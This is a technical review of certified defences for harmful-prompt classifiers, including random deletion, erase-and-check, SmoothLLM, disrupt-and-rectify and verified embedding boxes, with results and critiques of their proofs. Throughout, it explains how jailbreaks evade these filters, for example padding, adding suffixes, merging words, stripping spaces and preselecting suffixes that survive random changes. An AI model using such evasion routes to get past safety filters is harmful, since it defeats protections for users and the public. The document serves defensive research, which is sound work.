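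With two labels, their weaker condition guarantees only that the original label keeps more than zero votes after the attack. That would be enough for a system that refuses whenever a single copy is flagged, but theirs uses a majority vote. Even the weaker condition can't produce the reported figure, because with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, as in their experiments, unanimous votes would give a radius of at most seven at 70% visibility. At 30% visibility, where they report 22.5, the correct condition allows a radius of at most one.

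*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) combines a random choice of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings. Ordinary masking treats every replacement as equally severe, whereas this certificate accounts for both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move. For example, suppose a changed token is visible in 10% of the copies and its replacement moves the embedding by half the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Masking alone allows the vote share to fall by up to 0.1. With the noise, the old and new tokens' embeddings overlap by about 80%, so the vote share can fall by only about 0.02.

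The method selects tokens and draws Gaussian noise independently of the prompt's content, so an attacker's edits can't influence which tokens it selects. The finer certificate helps most against replacements with nearby embeddings, but an attacker can choose distant ones, for which the Gaussian noise adds little to the guarantee from masking. To handle added suffixes, the method reserves a fixed number of dummy tokens that the attacker may replace, which keeps the length constant. The certificate doesn't cover suffixes longer than the reserved space.

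## Certify insertions and deletions

A certificate for six substitutions doesn't cover even one added word, because the longer text is outside its perturbation set. Truncating the text to its original length doesn't help, because the insertion shifts every token after it.

The proofs fail for the same reason. Interval bounds need inputs of a fixed length because they use one box per position (*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*). The masking proof applies the same mask to both prompts, but after an insertion it leaves different words visible. Shifting the mask by one place makes the same words visible again, but the masked copy then contains one more mask symbol, so the base classifier may classify it differently.

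### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by deleting tokens instead of masking them. It drops each token independently with probability β, joins the remaining tokens in order and gives the result to the base classifier. It repeats this many times and counts the votes. The joined text doesn't show where tokens were deleted, so "how to steal passwords" and "please tell me how to steal passwords" can both become "steal passwords".

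Let p be the share of "harmful" votes on the original prompt. The kind of edit determines how far an attacker can lower p with r edits.

If the attacker inserts r tokens, a random copy of the attacked prompt loses all of them with probability β^r. The remaining tokens then form a random copy of the original prompt, which gets a "harmful" vote with probability p. Even if every other copy gets a "benign" vote, the attacked prompt still gets a "harmful" vote with probability at least pβ^r.

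If the attacker deletes r tokens, we can compare the attacked prompt with the copies of the original that lost the same tokens, which make up a share β^r of all copies. A share 1 − p of the original prompt's votes is "benign", and in the worst case all of these votes come from this group. The attacked prompt then keeps a "harmful" share of at least 1 − (1 − p)/β^r.

If the attacker replaces r tokens, the argument for masking each token with probability β applies unchanged, and the attacked prompt keeps at least p − (1 − β^r).

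For mixtures, the proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. The resulting bound is lowest when all r edits are substitutions. If the smoothed classifier flags a prompt when the vote share reaches ν, the certified radius in edit distance is therefore

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − p) / log β⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With β = 0.9, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.95, five edits leave at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.590) = 0.540, and six leave only 0.481. The radius is 5, as the formula in *RS-Del* also gives.

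| Attacker's edits | Guaranteed share after r edits | Radius at p = 0.95 | Radius at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | pβ^r | 6 | 6 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − p)/β^r | 21 | no limit |
| Any mixture | p − (1 − β^r) | 5 | 6 |

The corresponding table in *RS-Del* is easy to misread because it counts the edits that turn the neighbouring text into the text on which the votes were counted. A defender who counts votes on a known harmful prompt and wants to know how many insertions its classification withstands must therefore use the row for deletions, which gives 6. The row for insertions gives 21, but 21 insertions leave a guaranteed share of only 10%.

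The bound for mixtures of edits equals the masking bound, so at equal vote shares deletion certifies the same radius as masking while also covering insertions and deletions. The true radius may be larger, because the proof uses a looser bound than the best possible one. The best possible bound was too hard to compute because many different deletions can produce the same copy.

### Large radii on long files

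*RS-Del* tested the method on malware detection, with single bytes as tokens. The median radius followed the deletion rate almost exactly:

| Deletion rate | Median certified radius | Radius with unanimous votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 137 | 138 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 688 | 692 | 83.7% |

Without smoothing, the detector had an accuracy of 98.9%. Its votes could still be almost unanimous with 99.5% of the input deleted because the files are long. A radius of 137 bytes was typically about 0.06% of a file, which suggests files of around 250,000 bytes, so a copy still had more than a thousand bytes after deletion. At the same deletion rate, a 50-token prompt would keep a quarter of a token on average.

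The same experiments treated the two kinds of error differently by lowering the threshold for "malicious". This raised the median radius for malware at the 99.5% rate from 137 to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, a radius of 582 bytes requires a threshold of at most about 5% of the votes.

### Results on text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (*CERT-ED*, 2024) applied random deletion to natural language and extended the certificate to more than two classes. They compared it with RanMASK, the masking method, on five tasks. For both methods, they trained RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder, on texts with words deleted or masked. They computed each certificate from 4,000 such copies of a text, at a 95% confidence level. The table gives the results at the best of three deletion rates for each task.

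| Task (mean length in words) | Rate | Accuracy: unsmoothed / RanMASK / CERT-ED | Median radius: RanMASK / CERT-ED | Median number of certified texts: RanMASK / CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (38) | 80% | 94.8% / 93.9% / 93.3% | 2 / 2 | 10^12.3 / 10^12.7 |
| Film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% / 86.9% / 88.3% | 2 / 2 | 10^14.0 / 10^14.5 |
| Spam (228) | 90% | 98.0% / 97.7% / 97.8% | 6 / 6 | 10^37.5 / 10^38.7 |
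| Unreliable news (270) | 90% | 99.2% / 97.9% / 98.3% | 6 / 6 | 10^34.5 / 10^37.9 |
| Satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2% / 90.1% / 92.1% | 7 / 8 | 10^47.1 / 10^54.8 |

The last column counts the texts within each radius so that the two kinds of radius can be compared, since six edits of any kind reach many more texts than six substitutions. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so the count measures the size of the guarantee rather than the number of plausible attacks. Deletion did better on the four tasks with longer texts. On news topics at a 90% rate, RanMASK had a median radius of 4 and deletion had 3, probably because mask symbols preserve word positions, which matter more when only four words are left.

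Shorter copies also make deletion cheaper. Certifying a text took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.0 to 17.8 seconds for RanMASK.

Text-CRS, an earlier method, claims certificates for word insertion and deletion by limiting how far words may move. The comparison leaves it out because its radius in edit distance is zero for any text longer than two words, according to an appendix to *CERT-ED*. For example, deleting the first word of a 50-word text moves the other 49 words by one place each and an empty slot by 49 places, 98 in total, but Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most 50 for that text.

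*CERT-ED* also reports five attacks on 1,000 texts per task. Two of the attacks can insert words, two only replace them, and one changes characters. When the attacks ran directly against the smoothed classifiers, deletion was more accurate than RanMASK in 19 of the 25 comparisons in the results table (the paper's stated count is 20). Against TextFooler, which replaces words, accuracy on news topics was 22% for the unsmoothed classifier, 49% for RanMASK and 56% for deletion. When the researchers reused texts that had fooled the unsmoothed classifier, deletion was more accurate than RanMASK in 18 of 25 comparisons.

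RanMASK did better than deletion against the two inserting attacks on three of the five tasks, even though its certificate doesn't cover insertions. This may be partly because an attack counted as failed after ten minutes, and RanMASK is slower, which leaves time for fewer queries. On news topics, one of these attacks made 4,253 queries on average against RanMASK and 8,891 against deletion. On satirical news, the same attack ran out of time against both, so those results aren't evidence of robustness to it.

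### Match the deletion rate to the length

Deletion can leave many copies of a short prompt empty, which limits the certified radius in a way the radius formula doesn't show. At a 90% deletion rate, 35% of the copies of a 10-token prompt are empty. If the base classifier labels an empty text benign, the vote share can't exceed 65%, and the certified radius can't exceed 1. At an 80% rate, only 11% of the copies are empty and the limit rises to 2. For a 500-token prompt, a 90% rate may be too low. It keeps about 50 tokens, perhaps more than the classifier needs, and limits the radius to 6. A 99% rate would keep about five tokens and raise the limit to 67.

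Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate depend on the length n. In their experiments it is

β(n) = max(β₀, 1 − k/n),

where β₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of tokens that a text of average length keeps at that rate. With β₀ = 0.9 and an average of 230 tokens, k is 23. The rate is 90% for texts up to the average length, 95% at 460 tokens and 99% at 2,300. Above the average, every copy keeps about 23 tokens.

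The earlier proof fails because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. The original and attacked prompts can still produce the same copy, but the ratio of their probabilities of doing so depends on how many tokens the copy keeps. *AdaptDel* sorts the copies by this ratio and solves a knapsack problem, much as Chen and colleagues do for masks. The algorithm then tries radii of 1, 2 and so on. At each radius, it checks every split of the edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and it stops when one could change the label. The search is fast only because the deletion rate depends solely on the prompt's length.

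A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses the training data to choose how many tokens to keep in each group. On four tasks, the two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and the median number of certified texts by a factor of up to 10^30. Accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points compared with fixed rates. The gains came mainly from long texts, and results on short Yelp reviews were mixed.

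A direct harmful request is often only ten or twenty words long, so it would gain little. The rule is also weak against padding. If a 2,300-token prompt contains 20 harmful words, a copy that keeps 1% of the tokens contains an average of 0.2 harmful words, and a radius of a few dozen edits doesn't cover that much padding.

### A deterministic bound for convolutional networks

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, propose a certificate that needs no sampling. Their classifiers pass characters through convolutional layers, which slide filters along the text. A filter of width q multiplies the vectors of q neighbouring characters by fixed weights and adds the results. The classifier then sums the last layer's outputs over all positions and applies a linear head. A passage that merely shifts position therefore contributes the same amount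 to the sum.

They bound how much one edit can change the score by multiplying three factors:

- the dual norm of the head's weights, as in the linear guarantee;
- for each layer, the sum of the norms of the filter's q weight matrices;
- the length of the longest character embedding, or the largest distance between two embeddings if that is greater.

The certified radius is the score divided by this product, rounded down. During training, each layer's output is divided by its own factor, which keeps the product at or below 1 (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). A score of 2.7 then certifies two edits.

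On news topics, they report a verified accuracy of 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. Verification takes one pass through the network, and across their four datasets it was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with earlier methods. For a single edit, trying every possibility is also practical, because a 200-character text with a 60-character alphabet has only about 24,000 variants, compared with nearly 300 million for two edits.

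However, the stated bound is false for wide filters. An inserted character pushes the characters after it one place along every filter that spans the insertion, and the formula doesn't fully account for this. One counterexample is a text of 40 alternating letters, "abab…", with embeddings +1 for "a" and −1 for "b". One filter of width 12 has weights that alternate between +1 and −1, a second has the opposite signs, and the head adds their outputs after a ReLU. The score is 480. An extra "a" in the middle lowers it to 420, a change of 60, but the formula allows at most 1 × 24 × 2 = 48. This example doesn't show that the reported accuracies are wrong, since narrower filters may satisfy the bound. A defender would need to prove the bound for their filter widths before using the method.

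### What counts as one edit

These radii are in different units, so a radius of two characters can't be compared directly with a radius of two words. Replacing "cat" with "elephant" is one word edit but at least five character edits. In the malware study, the unit could be a byte or a whole machine instruction.

In *CERT-ED*, an edit changes one word, meaning a string of characters between spaces. The method deletes whole words from each copy of the text before RoBERTa's tokenizer splits what remains, so the certificate does not depend on the tokenizer. A misspelling may turn one token into four, but it still counts as one edit because any copy that loses the word loses all four tokens. The method must also join the remaining words with standard spaces. If the copies kept the original spacing, an attacker could change the spaces without making any edit that the certificate counts.

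A certificate for word edits also implies one for character edits. Most character edits change one word. Adding a space can split a word in two, which amounts to one substitution and one insertion, and removing a space reverses this. Each character edit therefore causes at most two word edits, so a radius of six word edits covers any three character edits. Removing every space from a request can quickly exceed that radius, since joining ten words takes nine character edits and ten word edits. For languages written without spaces, the defender needs a unit other than the word.

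If the defender deletes the tokenizer's tokens instead, the certificate measures edits in tokens. A typo that turns one token into four then counts as four edits: one substitution and three insertions. A radius of five covers one such typo but not two. Finding the most token edits that a single character change can cause requires checking how the tokenizer splits every variant.

### When one word separates a harmful request from a harmless one

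*RS-Del* notes that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat", so a classifier certified at radius 1 on that last sentence must mislabel at least one of the other two. The same problem arises with harmful prompts such as "How do I build a pipe bomb?", which differs in one word from "How do I recognise a pipe bomb?" At a 90% deletion rate, that word is missing from nine copies in ten, and the two prompts then produce the same copies. Their vote shares can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the first prompt gets 65% of votes for "harmful", the second gets at least 55%, and the smoothed classifier flags both.

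Better training of the base classifier can't remove this limit. The classifier can separate the two questions by majority vote only if the harmful one gets less than 60% of the vote, and its certified radius is then zero. Insertions add more conflicts. For example, adding "not" before "mix" turns "Which cleaning products should I mix to make a toxic gas?" into a safety question.

Heavy deletion therefore favours classifiers that recognise the subject of a prompt over those that recognise what the user wants to do. The results in *CERT-ED* are consistent with this. At a 95% deletion rate, accuracy was 97.8% on spam, where many words indicate the class, but 85.6% on film reviews, where a single "not" can decide the label. At 99%, accuracy fell to 68.0% on film reviews and to 25% on news topics, no better than guessing among four topics. None of the three deletion papers tested harmful prompts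 against harmless questions on the same subject, so their accuracies don't show how many such questions a deletion-smoothed classifier would block.

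## Certify detection when text is added to a harmful prompt

Random deletion guarantees that a harmful prompt is still detected after a handful of edits, but a jailbreak can add hundreds of tokens. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), appended text cut a linear probe's detection of harmful prompts from 100% to zero when the probe averaged over all tokens. Detection was unaffected when the average was weighted towards the harmful words.

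Adding text to a harmful prompt leaves the original request intact. The erase-and-check method of Kumar and colleagues searches for that request by deleting parts of the prompt and classifying what remains. Because the method only has to detect harmful prompts, it can give a much larger guarantee than the earlier methods.

### One flagged remainder is enough

Erase-and-check uses an ordinary harmful-prompt classifier as its filter. In the simplest mode, it runs the filter on the complete prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts, the method labels the prompt harmful.

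The theorem is that if the filter flags a harmful prompt P, erase-and-check also flags P followed by any suffix of at most d tokens. Because the suffix has at most d tokens, one of the texts that the method checks is the attacked prompt with the whole suffix erased. That text is P, which the filter flags, and erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt if the filter flags any of the texts it checks.

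The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover them all. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's internals or margin either, so the filter can be a linear probe or a large language model. Certified accuracy on a set of harmful prompts is at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. Unlike the certified accuracies in the previous sections, this lower bound doesn't fall as the permitted change grows.

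Some filters give random answers, as a language model does when it samples its reply. If such a filter flags P with probability p, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt with probability at least p. This guarantee is weaker against someone who can try again, because at p = 92%, as many as one in every 12 or 13 attempts could succeed.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that a majority vote over the same texts could certify at most d/2 added tokens. With d = 20 and 11 added tokens, 11 of the 21 texts still contain part of the suffix, and the filter might pass all 11, which is a majority. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged text, so it can certify all 20 added tokens. A low threshold helps random deletion in the same way. After r insertions, the guaranteed vote share pβ^r is small but never zero, so a defender who could check every copy and refused the prompt if any was flagged would detect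 it for any r.

### Suffixes, blocks and scattered tokens

An attacker can also put the extra text somewhere other than the end. In insertion mode, erase-and-check removes each block of up to d neighbouring tokens in turn. For an input of n tokens, with n ≥ d, this takes 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 checks, including one of the complete prompt. In infusion mode, the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, so it removes each set of up to d tokens in turn. The proof is the same in both modes because one of the removed blocks or sets is exactly what the attacker added.

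The table gives the number of checks for a 40-token input.

| Mode | Permitted addition | Checks for up to 3 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Text at the end | 4 | 21 |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Infusion | Separate tokens anywhere | 10,701 | about 6.2 × 10¹¹ |

The largest of these searches would take nearly two years at 10,000 classifications per second. Kumar and colleagues tested infusion only up to three tokens and knew of no attack that needed this mode. They also extended insertion mode to k separate blocks, which makes the number of checks grow in proportion to (nd)^k.

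Many jailbreaks surround a request with text on both sides, which counts as two blocks. If the request stays in one piece, the defender can instead check every passage of the input up to some maximum length. The longest harmful prompt in the tests by Kumar and colleagues had 33 tokens. A 500-token input contains 15,972 passages of at most 33 tokens, and if it contains an unbroken harmful request within that length, one of those passages is exactly that request.

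None of these modes covers changes to the request itself. If the attacker replaces one word of P, no remainder equals P, and detection depends on whether the filter flags some other remainder. Edit-distance certificates cover such replacements, but only up to a few edits.

The theorem is also stated in terms of tokens, but an attacker types characters. If a request ends in "bomb" and the attacker types "ardment" directly after it, a tokenizer may turn "bombardment" into a single token, and then erasing whole tokens can't restore the request. Kumar and colleagues convert what remains after each erasure back to text before classifying it, which helps when an insertion splits a word in two but not when two words merge. Erasing characters instead of tokens avoids this problem but takes more checks.

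### Results with Llama 2 and DistilBERT

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues reported 92% certified accuracy for Llama 2, which is the share of 520 AdvBench prompts that the filter flagged without an attack. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts. With d = 20, 97% of them passed in the latest version of the paper and 94% in another version. The checks took up to about 1.5 seconds per prompt on one GPU.

They then trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained encoder, on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts. They added shortened versions of the safe prompts to the training data so the filter would learn to pass fragments. The filter flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, for a certified accuracy of 100%. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, 98% of safe prompts passed. With a filter trained for insertion mode, more than 99% of safe prompts passed for blocks of up to 30 tokens, in less than half a second each.

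This data is easy to classify because the safe prompts ask about subjects such as Marie Curie or Halloween folklore, while the harmful ones explicitly mention bombs, fraud and drugs. A filter can do well just by recognising the subject. Even for prompts of the same kind, detecting 120 out of 120 shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 97.5%. Erase-and-check also guarantees nothing for any kind of harmful prompt that the filter misses when it is unaltered.

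To save time, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 20% of the remainders, and still detected over 90% of attacked prompts. Sampling loses most of the guarantee because the sample includes the original request only about one time in five. The high detection rate must come mostly from other remainders that resemble the request closely enough for the filter to flag them.

### The price in false alarms

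A benign prompt passes only if the filter passes every remainder. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of benign texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks produce a false alarm with probability

1 − 0.995²¹ ≈ 10%.

The remainders of one prompt share most of their words, so the filter's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. The filter makes an average of 21 × 0.005 = 0.105 errors per prompt, however those errors are distributed. If no prompt has more than one error, 10.5% of prompts trigger a false alarm. If the filter always gives all 21 remainders the same label, only 0.5% do. If the remainders fall into three groups, with identical errors within each group and independent errors between groups, 1.5% do.

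The upper limit holds for any pattern of errors, so a defender can plan with it. An error rate just under 0.005% per check would keep 21 checks within the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set. For 15,972 passages, a rate of about 0.000006% would be enough. Both rates may be stricter than necessary.

It's better to measure the combined procedure directly. Erase-and-check flags a prompt when the highest score among the remainders exceeds the operating threshold. The defender can compute this maximum for a large sample of benign prompts and set the threshold so that only 0.1% exceed it, which accounts for correlation. The higher threshold weakens the certificate, because fewer clean harmful prompts score above it.

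The sample has to contain prompts as long as those in real traffic. Kumar and colleagues used safe prompts that averaged only about 15 tokens, so raising d from 20 to 30 in suffix mode added few checks. Their results therefore don't show how many false alarms longer prompts would cause.

Erase-and-check raises some false alarms even with a perfect filter. Removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb", which is a harmful request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must also flag the question about the shelter, because the guarantee covers every continuation, including harmless ones. Training the filter to pass fragments of safe prompts can prevent this false alarm only by teaching it to miss the harmful request.

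### SmoothLLM assumes that attacks are fragile

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers added text only up to a set length, but it assumes nothing about how that text affects the language model. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that depends on such an assumption. It is based on the observation that automatically generated suffixes often stop working when a few characters are changed. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

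SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers comply with a harmful request. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote on the answers, not on the prompt. If more than half comply, it returns one of those, and otherwise it returns one of the others.

The guarantee assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let each copy change M = qm characters. If every replacement differs from the original character, the probability that exactly i changes fall in the suffix is

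C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for all i from k upwards gives α, the probability that one copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Robey and colleagues' formula for α has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). This looks like a misprint, because the resulting probabilities do not generally add up to 1.

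For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes per copy and k = 6, an average of ten changes fall in the suffix and α is 97.8%. With ten copies, the calculation gives a failure rate below one in ten million. However, only the vote calculation is proved. It relies on an assumption about how the language model reacts, namely that the attack breaks after six changes, which the defender can't check for a prompt they have never seen.

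The assumption also fails easily if taken literally. If two suffixes of the same length both work for the same request and differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable, because changing one into the other alters at least k characters without breaking the jailbreak. Random changes are very unlikely to produce another working suffix, so the defence can still work well in practice.

In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that appends gibberish, from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent jailbreaks. An attack they optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM did no better than the original GCG. But a stronger attack by Chen and colleagues often got past a similar defence.

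The defence also makes the model less useful because it adds the same typing errors to benign prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### A probability instead of a fixed breaking point

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replace the strict condition with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. They then prove that

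α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes fall in the suffix).

They estimate ε from attack data. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the success rate after k random character changes was close to 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. This curve stays above 1.3%, so no k satisfies the strict condition or gives an ε below 1.3%. For ε = 5%, the smallest suitable k is 6.

With the same 240-character prompt, α is now at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 92.9%. Ten copies then give a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000, below the 5% target in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example. Two copies would give 0.5%, since a tie counts as a successful defence.

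The proof requires ε to hold for the particular suffix under attack, but the curve shows an average over many suffixes. Suppose 95 out of 100 suffixes always fail after six changes and the other five always work. The average attack success rate is 5%, as in the example, but the vote almost always stops the 95 and never stops the five. The defence succeeds about 95% of the time, not 99.998%, and using more copies doesn't improve that rate.

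An attacker can make this worse by testing suffixes against random changes and sending only those that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to the copies during a single run, but the attacker can still select suffixes beforehand. ε also has to be measured separately for each kind of attack. A 2026 audit tested these conditions on fluent jailbreaks, which don't depend on an exact string of characters. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's data, PAIR generally lost effectiveness more slowly than GCG and levelled off at a higher success rate.

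### Disrupt the prompt, then rectify it

A garbled prompt can confuse the language model even when the request is harmless. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore repair altered copies of the prompt before the model answers them. They change characters or words in each copy at random, then rewrite it with an operation such as spell-checking, translation, summarising or paraphrasing. The model answers the rewritten copies, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. If the vote is to accept, the user gets an answer to the original prompt.

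Let α(q) be the probability that the model refuses one copy after a fraction q of the prompt has changed. From Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, Lin and colleagues prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

Here ε is the permitted failure rate of the whole defence. For 95% success with ten copies, the refusal probability α(q) must be at least 88.7%. With fewer than six copies, the formula requires α(q) to be above 100%, which is impossible. It therefore gives no 95% guarantee for the two-copy version that the paper recommends for speed. The paper describes the bound as tight, but the exact binomial calculation for ten copies requires an α(q) of only about 70%.

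The inequality is proved for any attack, but to use it a defender must know α(q) for the given prompt. Lin and colleagues assume that α(q) grows by at least a fixed amount L per unit of disruption, so that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term normally refers to a maximum rate of change and L is a minimum. If α(0) = 0 and each percentage point of disruption adds at least five percentage points to the refusal probability, ten copies need 17.7% disruption for 95% success. If disruption hardly affects an attack, L is close to zero and no realistic amount of disruption is enough.

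They argue that rectification increases L because it changes the prompt further. But a rewrite can also repair damage to the attack, so more changes may not necessarily lead to more refusals. The evidence that rectification helps comes from experiments, in which GCG succeeded against Vicuna 7.2% of the time without rectification and 0% of the time with the full method.

Lin and colleagues also compared the three defences on Vicuna. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column shows accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary instructions.

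| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Success of PAIR adapted to the defence | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify (best version) | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks but halved the share of instructions that Vicuna followed, a much larger loss than one would expect from Kumar and colleagues' results on safe prompts. Its theorem doesn't cover the PAIR results, because PAIR can reword the request itself. PAIR's low success rates therefore depend on the filter, and a better attack could succeed more often.

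Disrupt-and-rectify kept nearly all of the model's usefulness, but 38% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeeded. If the refusal probability had been at least 88.7% for each of these prompts, at most 5% of the attacks would have succeeded on average with ten copies. Many of the prompts must therefore have failed to meet the guarantee's condition.

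## Verify a region of representations

Certificates based on edit counts don't cover paraphrases. But if the encoder places the paraphrases of a request close together, a defender can draw a region around their representations to stand for all prompts with that meaning, then prove that the classifier flags every point in the region.

To conclude that the classifier flags every paraphrase, the defender would also have to prove that every paraphrase falls in the region. Nobody can do this without a formal definition of "the same meaning", so researchers instead generate paraphrases and count how many fall in it.

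### A box for each sentence

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues build a separate region for each sentence by generating rewordings, encoding them, and taking the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The convex hull, which contains only the vectors and their weighted averages, would fit more tightly but takes too long to compute in many dimensions. They instead shrink the box by rotating its axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most.

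The rewordings come from simple rules that insert, drop or swap characters, repeat or reorder words, and change verb tenses, and from two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, that rephrase whole sentences. The ANTONIO tool lets users change the rewordings, encoder, training method and verifier independently.

Casadio and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the classifier has to recognise which of the 6,800 sentences in the R-U-A-Robot collection ask whether the user is talking to a machine, since some laws require chatbots to disclose this. In the second, it has to recognise the 1,417 medical questions in a collection of 2,917, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Both tasks resemble harmful-prompt detection because missing a relevant question is worse than raising a false alarm, though neither involves harmful prompts.

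Their classifier is a small network with a hidden layer of 128 units, not a linear head, so checking a box requires a verification program. They mainly used ERAN, which is fast but sometimes fails to verify a safe box, and Marabou, which is more precise.

### Large boxes fail and small boxes are empty

The table gives results for an ordinarily trained network, with ERAN as the verifier. The first figure in each cell is for robot questions and the second for medical ones. The last column gives the share of newly generated rewordings that fell inside any box, verified or not.

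| Boxes | Boxes verified | New rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 either side of each sentence | 88.7% / 97.9% | 2.0% / 0.1% |
| 0.05 either side of each sentence | 0% / 5.0% | 38.5% / 28.5% |
| Around each sentence's rewordings | 1.8% / 50.1% | 47.7% / 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% / 0% | 50.9% / 37.1% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify because they contain little besides the original sentence, so reporting only the 97.9% figure would make a nearly useless certificate look excellent. Boxes around rewordings do better than boxes of a fixed width. For robot questions, they have about the same volume as the 0.05 boxes, but they contain more of the new rewordings, and slightly more of them pass verification. The figures in the last column are still optimistic, because the new rewordings come from the same original sentences and largely from the same rules.

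In their final experiment, Casadio and colleagues added Vicuna's rewordings and trained the network on the worst points they could find in each box. This raised the share of boxes that Marabou could verify from 2.6% to 21.9% for robot questions and from 58.7% to 73.5% for medical ones. For robot questions, the verified boxes contained only 21.7% of the new rewordings, so the certificate doesn't cover most of them, although the network recognised 94% of reworded test questions. For medical questions, the verified boxes contained 70.6% of the new rewordings, and the network recognised 95% of reworded test questions.

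The training also caused more false alarms. Of the sentences that the network flagged as robot questions, 95.7% were robot questions before the training, but only 85.1% were afterwards. A larger encoder, with 2.7 billion parameters instead of 22 million, didn't help, as only 11.6% of the robot boxes and 24.9% of the medical boxes passed.

### Sentences that don't belong in the box

A verified box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues reworded the sentences that were not robot questions and found that 101 of the 40,270 rewordings fell inside verified boxes, including "You a chump", from "Are you a chump?". These 101 sentences fell into three boxes, about 0.4% of the roughly 740 that passed verification. The paper reports 0.09% because it divides by all 3,400 boxes. In the medical task, none of the 12,709 reworded sentences fell into a verified box.

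This is encouraging, but the medical test is easy because the other sentences are about different subjects. Pairs such as "How do I build a pipe bomb?" and "How do I recognise a pipe bomb?" would be a harder test. If a harmless question falls into a box verified as harmful, the classifier is guaranteed to raise a false alarm. A harmful request in a box verified as benign is guaranteed to pass, which is more dangerous, so Casadio and colleagues verify boxes only for the class that the classifier has to catch.

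Building the box introduces some errors. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences and judged whether the original label was still correct.

| Rewordings | Label still correct, first annotator | Label still correct, second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, by rule | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions, by Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical questions, by rule | 90% | 98% |
| Medical questions, by Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

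The annotators often disagreed about which rewordings had kept their label, partly because it isn't always clear whether a question calls for the chatbot to identify itself. Some of Vicuna's failures are obvious, such as rewording "Where did my period go??" as a request for help finding something misplaced. A single bad rewording can make the box much too large, because the box has to include that rewording and everything in between.

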